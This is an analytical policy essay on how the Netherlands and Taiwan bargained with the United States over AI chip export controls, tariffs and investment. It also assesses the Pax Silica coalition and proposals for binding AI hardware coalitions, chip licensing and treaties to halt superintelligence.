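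The Senate was more receptive. In July, *Tech* (2026), which Senator Banks's office posted, reported that the leaders of the Senate's defence bill planned to include the MATCH Act and two other bills on AI chips. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that by late August the Senate's version included all three, and conservative groups were urging House leaders to accept them. The bill then gained support, which Stanciuc attributed to press reports, unrelated to the Netherlands, linking Nvidia's Jensen Huang to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China.

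On 5 December the act was still pending. Congress was negotiating the final defence bill and aimed to vote before its holiday recess. By then negotiators had reportedly replaced the ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission, which is closer to the House's version. Dutch and European lobbying may have contributed, but so may American chip companies, or lawmakers who wanted enough votes. If the act became law at the end of December, allies would have until about the end of May 2027 under the Senate's deadline, or the end of August under the House's.

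### Two readings of the Dutch record

On a favourable reading, the Netherlands did well for a country of 18 million people facing its main military ally. It decided for itself which machines to restrict, and its controls came later and covered less than Washington wanted. In the meantime, ASML sold many immersion machines to China. When the United States claimed jurisdiction over the two older models, the Dutch government regained control of licensing them within a year. It did not formally accept a policy of denying every licence, and ASML could still service machines in China. Two American administrations spent years negotiating for Dutch consent, which suggests they thought their own powers were an imperfect substitute for it. The MATCH Act may also be evidence of Dutch success, because Congress would not need to impose a deadline on a government that always complied promptly.

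On the less favourable reading, the relationship "mostly bent to US pressure", as Stan describes it. Dutch controls expanded from EUV to the newest immersion machines, then to older ones, then to measuring equipment, and no round ended with fewer restrictions than before. The Dutch got exemptions from rules the United States had written itself, but no known tariff cut, purchase or security guarantee. Even to regain the licensing decisions in 2024, they had to restrict the machines Washington wanted restricted. Now Congress may withdraw the exemptions and set stricter terms for earning them back.

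The two readings agree on most of the facts but compare the outcome with different alternatives. The Netherlands lost sales and freedom to decide compared with a world without American pressure, but it probably gained time, business and some control over licences compared with one in which the United States imposed controls directly on ASML. The second comparison is the better measure of Dutch bargaining power, because the United States had made clear that it would not drop the issue. By that measure, the veto had some value in most rounds after 2019, although the gains were delays and did not last.

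The Dutch case does not support the idea that an indispensable supplier can get whatever concessions it wants. It is also weak evidence of how much such a supplier could get, because the Dutch government seems never to have asked for much. The government had its own worries about Chinese espionage and military technology, and may have agreed with some of the controls. The United States could also have made concessions privately. Dutch officials would have reason to hide concessions that made them look as if they had set security policy in exchange for favors, and American officials would have reason to hide concessions that other allies might then demand.

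## What Taiwan gave and got for TSMC's chips

Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, so its technical veto over an AI coalition may be even stronger than the Dutch one. Yet Taiwan made most of the large promises in its January 2026 trade deal with the United States.

### The January 2026 deal

The United States and Taiwan signed the agreement through the offices they use in place of embassies, because the United States does not formally recognise Taiwan. *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet, sets out the main terms. Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan will guarantee at least $250 billion of credit for further investment. In return, the United States will limit its "reciprocal" tariff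 on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent. The rate had been 20 per cent, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Taiwanese companies that build chip factories in the United States will also be able to import a certain quantity of chips without paying future chip tariffs.

Taiwan also agreed to lower its trade barriers and buy more American goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* lists $44.4 billion of gas and oil, $25.2 billion of power equipment and $15.2 billion of aircraft and engines.

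The sums in the deal are much larger than what either side gave up:

| Promise | Made by | Size | Real cost to the side that made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the US | Taiwanese companies | At least $250 billion | The extra cost of building there instead of elsewhere |
| Credit guarantees | Taiwan's government | At least $250 billion | Losses on loans that companies fail to repay |
| Purchases | Taiwan | About $85 billion | The extra cost of goods it would not otherwise have bought |
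| Lower tariff | US | From 20 to 15 per cent | Lost revenue on goods that were not already exempt |
| Chip quotas | US | 2.5 or 1.5 times a company's new US capacity | Nothing, unless the US taxes those chips |

The tariff cut was probably worth a few billion dollars a year. Taiwan exported $198 billion of goods to the United States in 2025. About 65 per cent of its exports there were computing and communications products and electronic components, which were exempt from the reciprocal tariff, according to Sacks in *Trump’s Trade Policy Feeds Taiwan’s Growing U.S. Skepticism*. If the cut applied to everything else, about $69 billion, it would save roughly $3.5 billion a year, some of it for American importers.

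The cost to Taiwan is harder to estimate, because the companies will own the factories and keep the profits. If building in the United States costs 10 per cent more than building in Taiwan, and 2 per cent of the guaranteed loans are never repaid, the companies would lose $25 billion and the government $5 billion. On these invented numbers, Taiwan would need more than eight years of tariff savings to break even. The deal makes more sense for Taiwan as protection against tariffs that the United States had not yet imposed.

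### Protection from a future tariff

Section 232 of an American trade law lets the president tax imports he considers a threat to national security. In January the United States used it to impose a 25 per cent duty on a narrow range of advanced processors, but exempted anything imported for American data centres. As a result, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country largely untaxed in the first half of 2026, according to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026). *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) reports that a review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August.

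Losing the exemption would cost far more than the tariff cut saves. A 25 per cent US tariff on all of Taiwan's computing, communications and electronic exports would come to about $32 billion a year at 2025 volumes, nine times the estimated saving. In September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that companies producing chips in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect tariffs (The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026)).

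Like the Dutch exemptions from American export controls, the quotas are valuable only because of restrictions that the United States itself imposes or threatens. Unlike those exemptions, they also reward companies for moving production. While a factory is under construction, its owner can import 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying the duty. Once it is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times. For a factory designed to process 100,000 silicon wafers a year, the quota works like this:

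| Wafers a year | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-free imports | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| Made in the new US factory | 0 | 100,000 |
| Total the company can supply without duty | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Share made in the US | 0% | 40% |

The total stays the same, but 40 per cent of it now comes from an American factory. To supply more without paying duty, the company has to build more factories in the United States.

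Lutnick has also set a goal of 40 per cent, but accounts differ on what it covers. The Stimson Center describes it as meeting 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic factories by the end of President Donald Trump's term, which is the division the quotas would produce. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which would be a much larger demand because Taiwan also supplies the rest of the world. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, has called Lutnick's goal unrealistic.

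The deal does not protect Taiwan from every kind of tariff. In July the United States announced a 10 per cent duty on certain Taiwanese goods under a different law, Section 301 (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty*, 2026). It said that 60 economies, including Taiwan, had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour (Hsiao, *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*, 2026). The limits in the January fact sheet cover reciprocal tariffs and some Section 232 duties, so the new duty did not necessarily break the agreement, but a state that accepts a limit on one kind of tariff should expect that its partner can still impose others.

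### TSMC's $265 billion

TSMC originally promised to invest $65 billion in Arizona. It added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, bringing the total to $265 billion for 12 factories and packaging plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the January deal for the latest increase.

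Only that last $100 billion can be a result of the deal, because TSMC had already promised the other $165 billion. But the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the 2025 increase largely to the threat of American tariffs. In 2026, demand for AI chips was very high and most of TSMC's largest customers were American, so the company might have built some of the new plants without any pressure.

The American requests continued after July. In early September Lutnick said he expected Taiwan to announce another $20 billion to $30 billion of investment under the deal (Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026)). Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed plans for $20 billion. At the same trade show, Tien Wu of ASE, the world's largest chip packaging company, was discussing expansion abroad when he said, "I don't think we have a choice not to do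 that" (AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026)).

### Why a strong veto brings little leverage

The United States is Taiwan's biggest arms supplier and its most important supporter against China, which claims the island. American law requires the government to help Taiwan defend itself, but Washington deliberately leaves open whether it would fight if China invaded. *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (Wu and Lai, 2026) describes polls in which about half of Taiwanese people expect the United States to send soldiers. China flew about 5,448 fighter sorties towards the island during exercises in 2025.

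This dependence gives Taiwan a very low disagreement payoff, and so a weak bargaining position. Taiwan might lose its self-government if it lost American support, whereas the Netherlands would lose sales and goodwill but stay in NATO if it fell out with Washington over ASML.

Taiwan also lacks the outside option that other chokepoint states have. The Dutch government can point to Chinese customers who want ASML's machines. Taiwan can hardly threaten to take a better offer from Beijing, because Beijing wants the island itself. Sacks warns that growing distrust of the United States could lead many Taiwanese to conclude that unification is inevitable and that they should negotiate while they still have some leverage. Washington would have reason to fear that outcome, but a Taiwanese government could not use it as a threat without frightening its own voters.

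Refusing to sell chips would be nearly as hard. The chip industry produces about a fifth of Taiwan's GDP, according to a July analysis by the Stimson Center. *Taiwan's 'AI shield' needs ASEAN* (Iannone, 2026) notes that AI servers alone were on course to make up two fifths of Taiwan's exports in 2026. The United States is Taiwan's largest export market, so an embargo would ruin the companies that make Taiwan important.

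Washington's strongest threat is to abandon Taiwan to China, but carrying it out could also hurt the United States, because American AI companies would lose their main chip supplier if a war destroyed TSMC's factories. The United States cannot easily make that threat while it depends on those factories. It can make smaller threats, such as raising a tariff or delaying some missiles, which would hurt Taiwan more than the United States. Taiwan has no equally convenient small threat, because even a brief interruption in chip supplies would encourage its customers to find other suppliers.

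### Arms sales and the talks with Beijing

The fact sheet contains no promise to sell Taiwan arms or to defend it. In 2026 arms sales instead became part of Trump's negotiations with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping.

In January, the month of the trade deal, Congress approved a $14 billion package of American missiles, air defences and anti-drone weapons for Taiwan, which has since needed only Trump's signoff. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May, Trump told Fox News he was holding the sale "in abeyance" and that "it depends on China". He called it "a very good negotiating chip" (Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026)).

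Before Xi visited Washington in September, Beijing reportedly warned that it would cancel the meeting if Trump approved the arms package (*Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026)). Trump did not approve it. According to the US ambassador to China, Trump described arms sales to Taiwan as routine at the meeting and asked Xi whether China would like to buy American weapons too (Finley (2026), *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan*). Analysts expected further delay because the two leaders planned to meet twice more that year (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026)). When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the White House was still holding the package, and Xi told Trump that the United States "must keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan (ABC News, *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026)).

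Some of the delays have a less political explanation. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence expert, told Wu and Lai that American factories could not make enough missiles, partly because US forces were using the same kinds in the war with Iran. Taiwan was waiting for almost $30 billion of weapons it had already ordered, and some of those delays began before Trump took office. A separate $11 billion package from December 2025 was going ahead. A missile shortage can explain late deliveries, but not Trump's decision to withhold his approval, which he himself linked to China.

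Taiwan's disagreement payoff therefore depends partly on talks between Washington and Beijing that it does not attend. Beijing can offer Washington concessions that Taiwan cannot, such as buying American goods or easing export controls on minerals. If Beijing offers enough, the United States may reduce its support for Taiwan even if Taiwan has kept all its promises about chips.

Taiwanese officials have tried to link American arms to Taiwan's chips. The day after the Washington summit, a senior diplomat said that arming Taiwan was in the American national interest, partly so that it could keep supplying the world with semiconductors (AsiaOne's *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit* (2026)). Two former Trump aides had predicted in May that Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, would make the same argument if he and Trump spoke (Washington Examiner's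 *Taiwan will likely play its silicon ‘Trump card’ in security talks* (2026)). The argument is an appeal to American interests and involves no threat to withhold anything.

Türkiye did better over Sweden's entry into NATO, where its ratification and the American decision on fighter jets came within a day of each other. Taiwan agreed to the investments without getting a decision on arms in exchange, and then had less to offer when it wanted one.

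### How the payment weakens the veto

When Taiwan offers factories as its side of a deal, each one built in Arizona makes the United States a little less dependent on Taiwanese production. It also reduces the harm the United States would suffer if it abandoned Taiwan, which makes a threat to do so more believable. Paying cash or buying natural gas would have neither effect.

Taiwan's bargaining position may weaken faster than its share of production falls, because the United States will probably direct the first American-made chips to the uses it values most. Suppose weapons and the most important AI systems need a tenth of the advanced chips Americans buy. Once Arizona can supply that tenth, losing Taiwan would still be an economic disaster, but it would no longer prevent the United States from equipping its forces. The Council on Foreign Relations considers this level of domestic production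 achievable in the best case.

The United States can also reverse its side of the deal more easily than Taiwan can, because it can raise a tariff quickly, while TSMC cannot move a finished factory back to Taiwan. Taiwan's main safeguard is that TSMC will spend the money over many years. In May the Washington Examiner judged that TSMC could withdraw from its American plans with little harm to its profits. The company could therefore slow construction if the United States broke its promises, though each plant it completed would leave it with less to withhold.

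Taiwan has tried to limit the loss by keeping the newest technology at home. Cheng has said the most advanced research and manufacturing processes "must be carried out first in Taiwan". She called the January deal "an extension and expansion" of the island's technology industry and denied that it was a relocation (Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026)). TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the same month the company did not plan to make its "most leading-edge technologies" in the United States.

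TSMC plans to bring its 2-nanometre process to Arizona a year earlier than it first intended. This is compatible with Huang's statement if Taiwan has moved on to a newer process by then. The United States would get very good chips but would still need Taiwan for the best ones. A one-generation lead is valuable in AI because developers compete to train larger models at lower cost, but it matters less to a coalition that only needs enough capable chips for its members.

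TSMC's Arizona factories will not replace those in Taiwan soon. The first opened in late 2024, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, note that chips made in American factories would still have to go to Taiwan for packaging until Arizona could package them. They think the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence before 2030. In May 2026, before TSMC's latest pledge, industry analysts expected the Arizona plants to provide only 5 to 7 per cent of the company's output when fully operational. Sacks cites a forecast that the American share of world capacity for all kinds of chips will rise only from about 10 to 14 per cent by 2032.

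By these estimates, Taiwan will keep a strong technical position for at least several years. A coalition formed in 2027 would need Taiwan about as much as one formed today, but one formed in the mid-2030s might need it less. Taiwan therefore has reason to seek lasting commitments now, while the United States has reason to avoid them until more of its own factories are running.

### The argument for the silicon shield

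Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, has made the most direct case for the island's importance. In June, Lin (2026), in *Why Taiwan Holds the Key to the U.S.–China AI Superpower Race*, borrowed a comparison from Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who describes AI as a five-layer cake of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and argued that the system collapses if any layer is missing. In a *Foreign Affairs* article in November, he wrote that the United States needs an advantage in every layer to win its competition with China, and needs Taiwan to get it. He called Taiwan an "indispensable" partner and rejected Trump's claim that it had stolen the American chip industry.

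The State Department's response, which Voice of America (2026) published, was friendly but more limited. A spokesperson called Taiwan a global leader in advanced manufacturing and welcomed TSMC's additional $100 billion investment. That welcome shows the difficulty with Lin's argument, since the more convincingly Taiwan argues that the United States cannot do without it, the stronger the American case for building factories at home. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable AI can make it unstoppable* similarly warns that dominance in chips could cause tension with the Trump administration.

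The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chips deter a Chinese attack. Sacks describes two ways this is supposed to work. An attack would hurt China's own manufacturers by cutting off their chip supply, and other countries would help defend Taiwan to prevent a global depression. In a July analysis, the Stimson Center argues that the shield makes an attack substantially riskier for China but does not make Taiwan invincible.

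American export controls have weakened the first of these deterrents. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that a China without access to Taiwan's best chips has less to lose from a war that stops their production, and might even gain, because the United States would lose them too. They also think the factories in Arizona could give Beijing a reason to attack early, while that would still do great damage to American AI. But they expect politics to matter more than chips in any Chinese decision, and they list several reasons for Xi to wait, including a fragile economy and doubts about his army's readiness.

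If they are right, a coalition that asks Taiwan to withhold AI chips from China is asking it to give up some of its protection. TSMC's lost sales would not reflect that loss of protection, and a tariff cut would not make up for it. Taiwan could reasonably ask for weapons or a firmer security commitment, though it is in a weak position to insist on either.

The second deterrent depends on the United States and its allies, and some Americans do not want chips to influence the decision to defend Taiwan. Goldstein's *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) argues that TSMC's investment may look like "a large bribe" to draw the United States into defending the island, and that protecting chip factories cannot justify a war with a nuclear-armed China. By contrast, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* recommends that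 Washington use the dependence on Taiwan's chips to make a business case for stability, both at home and in Beijing.

Goldstein fears that TSMC's American factories will tie the United States to Taiwan, while many Taiwanese fear that the factories will let the United States abandon them. Both could be right at different times. As long as the Arizona plants need packaging, research and engineers from Taiwan, a war there would also damage the American investment, and each new plant gives the United States more to protect. Once the plants can operate without Taiwan, the United States will have less reason to care what happens to the island.

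## Pax Silica and designs for a binding AI coalition

Taiwan and the Netherlands bargained hardest with Washington in one-to-one talks. Pax Silica, the coalition the United States has built around AI hardware, requires much less of its members, and several chokepoint states have signed its declaration without any known concession in return. A coalition that could order its members to stop selling a product would probably meet more resistance.

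### What Pax Silica asks and offers

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American technology think tank ITIF. A 2026 statement on expanding access to AI had 35 signatories.

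The declaration covers everything from minerals and energy to chips, software and shipping. Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains* lists joint projects, shared investment and safeguards for sensitive technology among its commitments. Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) reports that the European Commission has confirmed the declaration is not legally binding. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) adds that it places no direct financial obligations on the Dutch.

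The rewards are modest too. Signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, but their companies appear ineligible for the consortia that will export them. In March the US State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would be about a thirty-sixth of the $9 billion in sales that ASML could lose under the MATCH Act, so it could not pay for serious Dutch controls.

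The Carnegie Endowment reports that some Indian commentators have called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The coalition's growth has brought it little closer to being such a club. Of the countries that joined after the launch, the Netherlands and Germany can stop the production of EUV machines, but most of the others add nothing to the coalition's power over lithography. A mining country such as Chile or Kazakhstan might still matter to the coalition's separate aim of depending less on Chinese minerals.

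### Early signatories, a late one and a guest

When Pax Silica launched in December 2025, Japan could have withheld chipmaking equipment and materials, and South Korea could have withheld fast memory. Both governments signed at the launch, and neither is known to have received anything that later signatories did not. Signing early did not protect them from American trade measures either. In July 2026 the United States announced new duties of 10 to 12.5 per cent on goods from both countries and from Taiwan, which had not signed.

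Japan and South Korea may have had little left to bargain over. In 2025 Japan had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea $350 billion, each in return for a 15 per cent tariff on most of its goods. Refusing the Pax Silica declaration, which imposed almost no burden on them, could have reopened those much larger deals. The founders presumably also had more say over the wording than countries that joined later.

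The Netherlands signed on 23 June 2026, half a year after attending the launch. The Dutch government (2026) said that membership would bring more financing for AI and more high-tech jobs, benefits that any signatory could hope for. On the same trip, Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, lobbied the US commerce secretary and members of Congress against the MATCH Act. *荷兰正式加入美方主导的所谓“硅和平”机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported his view that cooperation should be voluntary and equal. Signing may have earned him a friendlier hearing, though a minister from ASML's home country could probably have got those meetings anyway. The main benefit of waiting may have been the chance to sign alongside other Europeans, which made it harder for Beijing to single out the Netherlands.

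Taiwan attended the launch as a guest, together with the EU, Canada and the OECD, according to neglobal.eu's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. It has supported the declaration in a joint statement with the United States but has not signed it. Taiwan is probably not holding out, because it usually seeks more international recognition, and signing beside 25 governments would provide some. Most of those governments have no formal relations with Taiwan, and some might have hesitated to sign next to it for fear of China's reaction. Washington lost little when Taiwan didn't sign, since it had already obtained Taiwan's investment promises in the January trade deal.

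Pax Silica's low obligations thus seem to have removed most of the reason to hold out over it. Pax Silica left out the dispute between the Dutch and the Americans over export law. That dispute dates from 2018, so the low obligations did not push it into export law.

### The harder text of November 2026

The United States then tried to make the coalition more demanding. On 15 November it and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets out common definitions of the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect. The sensitive technologies include software, materials, know-how and production equipment. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the text also calls for stronger enforcement of national rules and proposes five working groups. The State Department called the declaration "a common baseline and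 a path to act on it".

All seven founders of Pax Silica signed, including Japan and South Korea, and so did India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but no EU country did. Before the ceremony, EU governments had complained about vague definitions, the use of the word "superintelligence" and a threat to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). *União Europeia com reservas em relação à Pax Silica* (Freitas de Sousa, 2026) lists the Dutch and French governments among the critics.

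The Netherlands signed an easy text in June and stayed away from a harder one five months later, which looks like a small natural experiment. But the new text is not binding either. It creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Dutch absence may also have been a matter of timing. The *Financial Times*, as summarised by 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign within days. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese official newspaper, still referred to the United States and nine participants.

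Definitions can matter even in a text without legal force. If the working groups use them to draw up a list of equipment, a government that accepted the definitions will find it harder to reject the list. Japan and South Korea can influence that work from the start, while a government still deciding whether to sign has less chance to do so.

Ten days after the San Francisco ceremony, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers met in Beijing and reaffirmed the importance of their consultations on export controls, according to the Dutch government's *Declaration of Common Understanding between the Netherlands and China* (2026). The document contains no purchases or other offers from Beijing, so it is weak evidence that the Netherlands has an outside option. But adopting controls aimed at China without warning would now be a little more awkward for the Dutch.

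### Joining compared with staying outside

A binding coalition would have to make membership better for each necessary state than staying outside. Outsiders may share in what the coalition achieves, so a state compares the coalition it could join with the one that would exist without it. The least it will accept for joining is:

cost of joining − penalty for refusing − (value to it of the coalition with it − value to it of the coalition without it)

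Suppose a complete coalition would be worth 100 to the other members and 30 to the Netherlands, before subtracting the Dutch cost of joining, which is 20. If the others can achieve 60 per cent of the aim by themselves, the Dutch get 18 of their 30 without joining. Joining would add only 12, which is 8 less than it costs, so they need a concession of at least 8. A negative number in the table means that the Dutch would join even if they had to pay.

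| What the others can achieve without the Netherlands | Least the Dutch would accept | Least they would accept if refusing costs them 15 | Most the others would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −10 | −25 | 100 |
| 60 per cent | 8 | −7 | 40 |
| 90 per cent | 17 | 2 | 10 |

The Dutch can demand the most when the coalition cannot work without them, but that is also when they would settle for the least, because by refusing they would lose all of a result they value. As the other members become more able to manage alone, the most the Dutch could demand falls and the least they would accept rises. A substitute for ASML would therefore reduce the risk of holdout but give the Dutch more reason to stay outside the coalition and still enjoy its benefits.

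In the last row, Dutch membership would add 10 for the others and 3 for the Netherlands but cost 20, so no bargain is possible without a penalty, and none is needed. A threatened penalty of 15 and a payment of 2 would still get the Dutch to join, but the whole group would be 7 worse off than if it had gone ahead without them and without a penalty. This is a reason to assess what a reluctant state would add before putting pressure on it.

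Countries can benefit from a voluntary agreement without joining it, which also limits how large it can become. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett modeled pollution treaties that countries are free to leave and found that many countries would take part only when cooperation achieved little more than acting separately. A chip coalition differs because a few of its members may be indispensable, and the rest cannot simply carry on if one of those leaves.

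### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed one such coalition in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It would secure its AI supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. Members would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in return for their support.

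If Taiwan refused to join, the coalition would lose most of its advanced chips and could not develop AI rapidly. If the Netherlands or Japan refused, it could undo much of the effort to deny China advanced chips by letting its companies keep selling chipmaking machines there.

The offer suits neither kind of state very well. A share in the benefits of advanced AI would appeal most to countries that could not otherwise get one, and Amodei sets out no separate terms for countries that supply the hardware. ASML would lose its Chinese sales at once, while the benefits would come later and depend mainly on American companies. Taiwan would gain a great deal if the coalition's military superiority protected it, but it would need a commitment to its defence, which Washington has avoided giving for decades.

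Some critics doubt that the coalition would be worth joining on any terms. The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that a race to build AI more capable than humans would end with nobody, including the winner, in control of it. If Tegmark is right, the coalition surplus is negative, and a Dutch refusal that slowed the race would benefit the other members. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which seemed close to dominance through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. Taiwan's chip factories would be an obvious target.

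These objections affect the bargaining even if they are mistaken. A government that finds them plausible will place little or no value on the coalition's success. In the earlier example, the Dutch would then accept no less than the full 20 unless they faced a penalty, no matter how indispensable they were.

### Licences backed by trade in hardware

Other proposals would make access to AI hardware depend on following safety rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) suggests an international organisation that would certify whole countries, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national air-safety oversight. Members would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to export AI hardware to them. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) combines domestic regulation, shared benefits for members, and export controls against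 states that would undermine the arrangement.

Any country that can make the hardware could defeat such a scheme by selling to uncertified buyers. But the main penalty, losing access to AI chips, is most effective against countries that cannot make them. Threatening to cut Taiwan off from advanced processors would be pointless, because it manufactures them. Banning imports from Taiwan would hurt it badly but would also deprive American data centres of their servers. The schemes are therefore better for making customers obey rules than for recruiting suppliers, who need another reason to join.

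Some of the enforcement might be built into the chips. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined offline licensing in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). A chip would perform only a limited amount of work before its owner had to obtain a new licence. The chip's designer, usually an American company, would therefore keep leverage over hardware it had already sold. Dutch consent would matter less for those chips, but licensing would not restrict chips that China makes with ASML's machines. Buyers might also distrust a processor that a foreign government could disable, and some would try to remove the restriction.

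### Treaties to halt superintelligence

The strictest proposals would stop countries from developing AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that such AI could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require monitoring of training above 10²². Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors in facilities that inspectors can monitor.

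Either the United States or China could stop the treaty by refusing to join. The treaty mainly offers each of them the other's restraint, backed by inspections. A government that fears losing control of AI would value that restraint highly, but one that expects to win the race would see little benefit in it. Concessions from a smaller country would be unlikely to change a superpower's mind, because the superpower would be giving up what it considers a decisive advantage.

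With China inside the coalition, the Netherlands could no longer turn to Beijing for a better offer. The United States and China together could also put far more pressure on a holdout than the United States could alone. But a halt would cost the suppliers more than controls on China do, because demand for their products would fall everywhere. Taiwan, whose economy depends most on chips, would have good reason to ask for large compensation or permission to keep making chips for other uses.

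Taiwan's participation would also raise a legal problem, because China objects to treating it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and a chip treaty could use a similar formula. Beijing could then demand something in return for agreeing to the wording.

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that middle powers form an agreement first and then press the superpowers to join. The chokepoint states would then be founders and the United States the holdout, which reverses their usual positions. Their control of inputs would give the chokepoint states some leverage, but the United States could threaten ASML's parts supply and Taiwan's security in return. The Netherlands and Taiwan would each need to trust the other founders to share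 the harm from American retaliation.

### Entry rules

A coalition can try to prevent holdout through its rule for coming into force, for example by setting a membership threshold without naming the countries that must join. This works if other countries can make up for a refusal. South Korea has about 83 per cent of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, so a threshold of 80 per cent would make it indispensable. A threshold low enough to meet without South Korea would let the coalition start with less than a fifth of the supply. No threshold helps with EUV machines, because the Netherlands supplies all of them.

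The opposite approach is simultaneous contingent signing, in which no obligation begins until every necessary state has signed. In theory, this would remove the advantage of signing last. It would also reassure the Netherlands and Japan that neither would restrict its companies while the other took the orders. But if one necessary state refused, no state would be bound, and China could keep buying machines until the last one signed.

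A deadline and a waiver would reduce these risks. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, set demanding conditions for coming into force but let each country waive them for itself. Countries that waived them were bound early, while Brazil, which ratified without a waiver, was not bound until 1994. A chip agreement could likewise let willing states begin after six months. But a supplier that expects its partners to use the waiver can again gain by waiting.

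### Payments and votes

Side payments can persuade a state to join a coalition that would otherwise leave it worse off. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, created a three-year fund of $160 million to help poorer countries comply. They planned to increase it to $240 million if China and India joined, and both had joined by the end of 1992. The parties risked little by offering the extra money, because it was available only if both countries took part.

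Voters would be less willing to pay a rich country such as the Netherlands, particularly if the money went to ASML's shareholders. Guaranteed orders might be easier to defend, because the other members would at least get machines for their money. When demand is as high as it was in 2026, a guarantee would cost the buyers little, but it would also be worth little to ASML. It would become valuable to ASML in a slump, but that is also when the buyers would most want to get out of it.

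Paying one supplier also encourages others to ask for payment. If the Netherlands received compensation for ASML, Germany could request the same for the mirror maker Zeiss. A common formula, such as half of the profit lost on banned sales, would leave less room for haggling. But members would then have to agree on how much a company would have sold without the ban, and most of that information would come from the company itself.

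Giving members votes would cost no money and would address the Dutch complaint that an American official would decide what a Dutch company may sell. But a rule requiring everyone's consent would give a veto to members that supply nothing. Weighted votes could avoid this. Major decisions at the International Monetary Fund need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block them alone. A chip coalition could let each state that supplies a needed input block additions to the control list, but not enforcement of the existing list.

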